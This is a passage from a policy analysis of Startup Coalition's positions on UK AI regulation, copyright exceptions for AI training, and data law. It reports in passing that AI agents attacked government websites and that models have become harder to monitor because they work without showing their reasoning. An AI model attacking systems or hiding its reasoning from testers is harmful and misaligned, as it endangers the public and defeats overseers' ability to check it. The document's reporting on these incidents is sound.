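A year later the group published the *AI Index* (Dacombe and Ali, 2026), a profile of the 1,000 British AI companies that had raised the most private capital. The index combines data from the research firm Beauhurst, used to select the companies, with a survey of founders and roundtable discussions. The companies had raised £20.2 billion between them, were worth more than £45 billion and employed over 35,000 people in 2025. Around 400 sell business services, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). Finance and health are the next largest sectors.

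The average company in the Index has therefore raised about £20 million and employs about 35 people. These are the industry's more successful companies, because a ranking by money raised leaves out those that are very young or have grown on their own sales. The ranking also tends to select companies with a lot of private funding. This affects the finding that 98 per cent of the companies' funding is private, which Berchem, in *The Startup Coalition's new AI Index*, reports among the reasons for more spending.

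The Index is also a rare case where the group's sponsor is public. Computer Weekly's *UK's AI plan of action needs to shift into overdrive* names it as CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI and has invested £2.5 billion in Britain. CoreWeave's foreword mistakenly gives the £45 billion valuation as the amount raised. The company would benefit from a larger British AI industry, but Dacombe and Ali also recommended opening the public AI Research Resource to startups, which might then need to rent less from CoreWeave.

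### Labour's promise of a law

Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, promised to seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told companies that the bill would make their existing voluntary agreements with the government legally binding. The bill would also turn the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, into an arm's-length organisation, according to UKTN's *Getting AI legislation right for startups must start with a shared definition*. The government later renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, but the bill did not appear.

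The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill either. It included a Regulating for Growth Bill, which Hallas explained to the group's subscribers requires regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive to give priority to growth alongside their main duties. The bill also allows faster sandboxes and pilot schemes in fields such as AI and defence. Some websites have wrongly presented it as a frontier AI law. Hallas was "very pleased" about the sandboxes, which the group had campaigned for. He didn't mention the missing AI bill, and no later post from the group about a frontier law has been found.

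Pressure for a law grew that autumn, after AI agents from American companies attacked government websites in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, resisted at first. He said Britain's copyright law and its lack of the necessary power and data centres already amounted to a ban on "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human abilities. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), a lawyer said that Narayan was overstating the position and that no British law was specifically about frontier models.

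By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers then proposed a new clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

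Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law on frontier AI on 6 December. He argued that Britain might lose access to the best models if it acted alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

### The case for a law

Supporters of legislation want to stop relying on the goodwill of AI companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs, points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the Institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. A developer can release a model even if the Institute thinks it is unsafe. The MPs wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. They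 listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, bases its case on who can be held responsible. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, told Breese that only the companies behind the AI agents in that year's attacks could have changed the outcome, so only they could be held responsible. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced a broader bill that would create an AI authority and require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible officer. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

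Voluntary testing produces results. The AI Security Institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But in December 2026 the Institute reported that models were becoming harder to monitor, because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. When testers can learn less from a model's output, they need more access to the developer's records and systems, which a company is more likely to refuse than a routine test. A law could compel that access, but researchers would still have to develop the testing methods that don't yet exist.

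Reynolds replied that rules are useless if there is nobody to regulate. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, as the MPs acknowledged. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have large offices there. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, added that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain.

### Would a frontier law burden startups?

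The answer depends first on whom the law covers, and the proposals vary widely.

| Proposal | Who would have duties | Would they apply to an ordinary AI startup? |
|---|---|---|
| EU's draft AI Act | Mainly makers and users of AI for high-risk purposes, such as hiring | Yes, if its product had such a purpose |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI | Yes |
| Labour's 2024 plan | Developers of the most powerful models | No |
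| MPs' 2026 report | Mainly frontier developers, with wider changes to liability and digital rights | Possibly, depending on the wording |

A law like Labour's would directly affect very few startups. In the group's paper on AI partnerships, Ali wrote that few startups have the computing power, data and specialists to develop foundation models, the large models on which other products run. Legislators can also exempt small firms outright. California's 2025 frontier law reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Without such an exemption, a startup might come under the law just as it began to challenge the incumbents, which would give some force to the argument that regulation protects them. With an exemption, the largest companies bear the cost, which is the reverse of what Coadec feared from the Online Safety Bill.

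The indirect effects could be larger. Dacombe and Ali warned that the application layer, meaning products built on other companies' models, "operates at the pleasure of the lower layers". Berchem reports that they used this point to argue for international collaboration and investment. Engine, an American startup group that doesn't speak for Startup Coalition, goes further in *Mapping the future*, arguing that requirements for foundation models "will reverberate across the ecosystem".

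Higher prices are probably the smallest of these effects. Suppose a developer with £10 billion in revenue spends £20 million a year on compliance and passes all of it on to customers. Prices would rise by 0.2 per cent, and a startup that spends £200,000 a year on access to models would pay another £400.

Losing access to a model, or getting it months late, would be much worse, because the startup's American rivals would already be using it. In 2024 Meta withheld new Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The risk depends on what the law requires. Kyle's plan would have given companies little new reason to avoid Britain, because it would have made promises they had already given legally binding. A power to block releases would give them more reason to stay away. Stricter rules on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also deprive startups of a cheap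 alternative.

A frontier law could also help startups. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can't fully inspect that model, but customers may still sue the company when the agent does damage. Clear duties for the model's developer could move some of that liability to the firm best able to prevent the harm. The MPs also expect Britain to export AI assurance, which involves testing AI systems and checking developers' claims about them. Some of the companies selling it would be startups.

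Startup Coalition does not appear to have said publicly which of these effects it expects or whether it would accept a law that exempted its members. It already surveys AI founders, so it could ask how many depend on a single developer's model and how much a three-month delay would cost them.

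## Copyright, training data and data protection

Startup Coalition has taken a much clearer position on copyright than on frontier AI. It wants British companies to be allowed to train AI models on anything they can lawfully read, without asking or paying the copyright owners. Lawyers treat such training as a form of text and data mining (TDM), the copying and analysis of large amounts of material by computer.

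### What the law allows

Copyright protects how an author expresses something but not the facts, so anyone can read a hundred news reports about interest rates and write a new article from what they learned. Training an AI model on the same reports normally means having to copy them, which requires the owner's permission unless an exception applies.

Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which Parliament added in 2014, is a copyright exception that lets researchers copy works they can lawfully read in order to analyse them by computer. It covers only non-commercial research, so a startup that plans to sell its model can't rely on it.

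British copyright law applies only to copying done in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a British company, but Stability showed that it had trained its model in the United States. The court also held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy only if it contained or reproduced somebody's work, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That ruling was under appeal when the report came out.

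In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on four options, numbered 0 to 3. Suppose a ten-person British startup wants to train a model on articles from 200 news sites that anyone can read for free.

| Option | Could the startup copy the articles? | What else would affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0: leave the law alone | Only with the publishers' permission | No new duties |
| 1: require licences in all cases | Only with the publishers' permission | Transparency rules; foreign models it builds on would have to comply with UK copyright law |
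| 2: broad TDM exception | Yes, from all 200 sites | Publishers could still put up paywalls or block its software |
| 3: TDM exception with an opt-out | Yes, except from sites that had opted out | Transparency rules, and the cost of checking for opt-outs |

The government preferred Option 3, whose effect would depend on how many copyright owners opted out. Matthew Sinclair of the trade association CCIA told peers that 48 per cent of news publishers were already blocking OpenAI's web crawler, a program that collects web pages, in 2023. If the same share of the startup's 200 sites opted out of training, the startup would lose 96 of them unless it bought licences.

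Option 1 might hurt the startup most by making the model it builds on unavailable. Small British firms usually take an existing model, often American, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own material. If the American developer withdrew from Britain to avoid the new rules, the startup could be left without a product even if it had licensed every article.

None of the options would let the startup's model reproduce the articles for its customers. The exceptions cover copying for analysis, and publishers could still sue over the output.

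### The option Startup Coalition chose

Startup Coalition supported option 2 in its response to the consultation. According to the UK Government report, the group said no other option would bring Britain closer to rival countries, and that the others would entrench the gap between startups and "tech giants". It added that developers would train on British works abroad whether or not the owners had opted out, so Britain would lose only "the economic upside".

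Vinous Ali, the group's deputy director, had already told MPs that option 2 was "our preferred option", according to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2025). She objected to option 3 mainly on practical grounds, because the tools for opting out were not standardised and a startup would have to keep checking whether copyright owners had changed their minds. She feared that the largest firms would "pay their way through" while small ones were locked out. If ministers rejected option 2, she said, they should at least go no further than the EU.

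James Smith runs Human Native AI, a marketplace where AI companies buy data from its owners. He told the same MPs that Startup Coalition represents his company, but he differed from the group in asking the government to do more to support licensing. A broad copyright exception would help startups that need data but could take business from those that sell it. When the chair asked whether developers could identify every creative work in a model's training data, Smith said they could and Ali said they could not.

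The large technology companies were also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured a broad exception, and Microsoft asked the Lords for a commercial TDM exception in its written evidence (AIC0012). Google supported a modified option 3. Coadec, whose first campaign was a Google-sponsored report in favour of looser copyright, this time asked for more than Google did.

### Would Britain only be matching its competitors?

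By March 2026 the group was asking for less, at least in public. On the day the government was due to report to Parliament, Ali and Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, wrote an article for City AM, *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*. They said Britain should "at minimum" keep pace with its competitors, and that copyright owners should have "mechanisms to express their rights".

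Option 2 has no such mechanism. Three months earlier, Walker and Ali had given evidence together to a Lords inquiry. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Walker supported option 3 and Ali asked for a broad exception covering commercial use. The article looks like a compromise between them, but it doesn't say that Startup Coalition has given up on option 2.

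Ali and Walker wrote that Britain's closest competitors "already all offer more supportive environments". That is broadly true of the four places they named, although the laws there differ greatly.

- **United States:** Developers rely on fair use, which courts judge case by case, partly by the effect on the market for the original work. More than 70 copyright cases involving AI have reportedly begun there. Ali and Walker acknowledged that the framework is contested, but it gives developers a defence that may fail, which is less than the "legal basis" they described.
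- **Japan:** The exception covers AI training if the purpose is not for people to enjoy the ideas or feelings in the work, and if it doesn't unreasonably harm the owner. Official guidance excludes generating similar material and copying from sites that use technical blocks.
- **Singapore:** The law allows commercial mining of any work the user can lawfully access. This is the closest match to option 2.
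- **European Union:** Anyone may mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, as Ali and Walker said. Courts are still working out what counts as a valid opt-out.

The EU is probably the least permissive of the four, so option 3 would have met the article's minimum. Ali and Walker also left out countries that hadn't loosened their laws. Canada had no TDM exception, and Australia had ruled one out in October 2025. But *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (Stan, 2026) reports that two leaders of the British campaign, Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex, were warning Australians about a similar plan in September 2026. India was considering a scheme that would let developers use any lawfully accessed work but require them to pay for it.

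According to the article, British AI startups had raised around $8 billion in the previous year, about a third of all venture capital invested in UK technology. This arguably helps the other side, because investors put in that money under the copyright law Ali and Walker wanted to change, though they might have invested more under a different law.

### The creative industries' case

Publishers, musicians and other copyright owners reply that the law doesn't need fixing. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times told MPs it was "completely clear" that AI companies had breached UK copyright law. The British Copyright Council also denies that the current rules are ambiguous. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) explains that a Lords committee largely agreed, blaming unlicensed use and a lack of transparency rather than outdated law.

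They are right that the startup in the example needs permission if it downloads the articles in Britain to train a commercial model. Rogerson's claim about past breaches is less certain, because the largest developers say they train their models outside Britain.

The owners also argue that opt-outs don't work. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It covers only the site it sits on, so a photographer whose picture appears on 50 other people's sites can't use it to protect the picture there. Some crawlers ignore the file. Others also supply search engines, so a publisher that blocks them may lose readers. Sebastian Posth, who helped develop a newer standard, told MPs that it generates a code from the work, so an opt-out can apply to copies elsewhere. But he said the technology was still at an early stage.

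Ali and the owners therefore agreed that the tools weren't ready, but she wanted an exception without an opt-out and they wanted no exception. *Copyright and AI* (2025), by academics at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, also described opt-outs as hard to implement.

Owners also point out that licensing already happens. The Independent Publishers' Guild said 39 per cent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in talks to do so. Most British publishers are small, so this is good evidence that small owners can take part in licensing. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *written evidence (AIC0001)* adds that the EU's opt-out has not produced a strong licensing market.

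News publishers have a further reason to object. Sajeeda Merali of the Professional Publishers Association told MPs that when a chatbot answers a question, the reader doesn't need to visit the publisher's site, so the publisher loses advertising or subscription revenue. A model trained on 200 news sites could become a competitor to all of them. Ali's comparison with a student who learns from books without copying them doesn't address this problem, because one student can't replace a newspaper for millions of readers.

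### Do startups lose more than large developers?

The case for an exception that helps startups in particular depends on whether licensing and legal risk are a heavier burden for them than for OpenAI or Google. There is good reason to think they are. Smith told MPs that each licence involves its own negotiation, contract and technical work. If that work cost £5,000 per licence (a made-up figure), a startup would spend £200,000 on agreements with 40 newspapers before paying for a single article. The same amount would be a negligible expense for OpenAI.

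Large developers also find it easier to train abroad, because they can afford the legal advice. Some own social networks and can train on their users' posts. The UK Government's impact assessment *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most reported licensing deals were between large copyright owners and large developers. Allied for Startups' *AFS' Position on the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* says that licensing at scale is often "economically impossible" for young companies.

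There is little evidence about what happens when startups ask for a licence, and it appears to conflict. Ali told peers that some startups had approached small copyright owners and received no reply because the owners were holding out for deals with the largest developers, but she didn't say how many startups. The Association of Independent Music, which represents small record labels, told the government that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached them. Both accounts may be true, but neither shows how often startups seek licences, what prices they are offered or how many give up.

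A copyright exception might also help startups less than Startup Coalition suggests. The group told the government that many British startups work at the "application layer" and fine-tune existing models. These startups are less able than large developers to move that work abroad, so British law matters more to them. But fine-tuning often needs specialist data that isn't on the open web, such as medical records, and the exception wouldn't give startups access to it.

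Ali warned peers that a startup might be liable for material inside an American model that it cannot inspect. The Getty ruling reduces that risk for models that contain no copies, but the startup still has to rely on the developer's word about what the model contains.

Sinclair told peers that a study for CCIA had valued a TDM exception at 20 to 40 per cent of expected AI investment in Britain, or about £1 billion to £2 billion a year. This is the largest estimate of the benefits, but it is not specific to startups. CCIA's members include some of the largest AI developers, which would gain from the change. The committee was not persuaded and warned that weakening copyright would be a "poor bet", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*.

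Licensing is therefore probably harder for startups, but nobody has shown by how much, or that a broad exception is the best remedy. A marketplace like Human Native's could cut the cost of negotiating without removing the owners' right to refuse. CREATe suggested letting companies use works during research and development, then requiring licences and transparency once a product goes on sale. The startup in the example could then find out whether its model worked before paying for the articles.

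### The government's decision

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Of these, 81 per cent supported option 1, 10 per cent supported option 0 and 3 per cent supported option 3, the government's proposal. Option 2 had the least support. Many people sent template letters written by campaigners, and creators and copyright owners far outnumbered technology firms. The result is strong evidence that many creators objected and organised well, but it doesn't measure opinion among the public or startups.

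On 18 March 2026 the government published its report and impact assessment. It dropped its preference for option 3 and declined to take option 2 forward "at this time". It also decided not to apply British copyright law to the training of models abroad. The law did not change, and ministers promised more research and voluntary good practice on transparency.

The impact assessment partly supported the group's position. It described option 2 as the "most enabling" for the AI sector and said that current law significantly constrained training general-purpose models in Britain. But the evidence was too uncertain for it to put a monetary value on any option, and the accompanying report found that option 2 carried the greatest risk to copyright owners' income.

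Startup Coalition lost the argument for option 2, but its members avoided option 1, under which they might have lost access to foreign models. The government is still considering a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research. That could help a company looking for new medicines, but probably not one that wants to summarise the news.

Narayan, the AI minister, later went further than the group had. Breese reports that he claimed Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, partly on the grounds that copyright made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier large language model there. But a developer could do so lawfully with licences, although getting enough of them might be impossible in practice.

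Copyright owners have since concentrated on transparency. In October 2026 newspaper executives and editors asked the prime minister to back a transparency bill, according to *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* (Tobitt, 2026). Startup Coalition does not appear to have commented on the bill. In 2025 Ali had told peers that startups could not meet transparency rules detailed enough to get individual creators paid, because storing and searching so many records would cost too much.

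### Personal data and the GDPR

In a 2022 survey of founders, 40 per cent named acquiring data as their biggest operating cost, and 52 per cent expected missing datasets to be their main barrier. Coadec had good reason to treat data as a priority, but the figures don't show which law, if any, caused these problems. A dataset may be missing because of copyright or privacy rules, or because nobody has collected it.

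Coadec also wanted to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which Britain kept after Brexit. It cited a study of the law's effect on the number of apps as evidence that privacy rules hold back new products. Fewer apps would be a real loss, but counting them doesn't show whether the public is worse off, because a useful health app and a torch app that secretly collects its users' contacts each count as one.

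The group wanted to keep some of the EU's standards because it hoped to preserve "data adequacy". This is the EU's formal decision that British law protects personal data well enough for companies to send it to Britain without extra safeguards. Without it, a startup with French customers might need lawyers to draw up special contracts, which a large firm could afford more easily. Keeping adequacy limits how far Britain can loosen its rules, since the EU can withdraw the decision.

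### Smart Data and the Lords amendments

Startup Coalition asked for more regulation in its 2025 evidence on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It argued that without the bill's Smart Data powers, data sharing outside banking would probably stay "patchy or voluntary". The powers would allow an app to fetch a household's energy records and look for a cheaper tariff. The group based its case mainly on Open Banking, which is mandatory for large banks and has over 12 million users.

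Startup Coalition favours Smart Data and a broad text and data mining exception, both of which would give startups more data. Smart Data depends on the customer's consent, whereas the exception would remove the need for the copyright owner's consent.

It told Parliament that Smart Data could be worth over £27 billion to the economy, but didn't say over what period. The footnote links to a report for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The file name suggests that the report dates from September 2018, so the estimate was probably several years old and made when Open Banking had barely started.

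In its submission, the group urged Parliament to pass the bill "as originally introduced". By then the Lords had added copyright amendments, led by Baroness Kidron, that would have applied British rules to models trained abroad. Taken literally, the request meant removing those amendments, but the submission never mentions copyright or gives a reason for removing them. The group may simply have wanted to avoid delay, which it also mentioned.

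Ali's evidence to MPs on 4 February 2025 shows that the group opposed the copyright changes, which the written submission alone would not prove. She told them the Kidron amendment was a "big hurdle" for the technology sector, because developers might be unable to offer their models in Britain at all.

Parliament passed the Act, including the Smart Data powers, in 2025. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) explains that the copyright dispute ended in a requirement for the government to report on the issue. That requirement led to the documents of March 2026.
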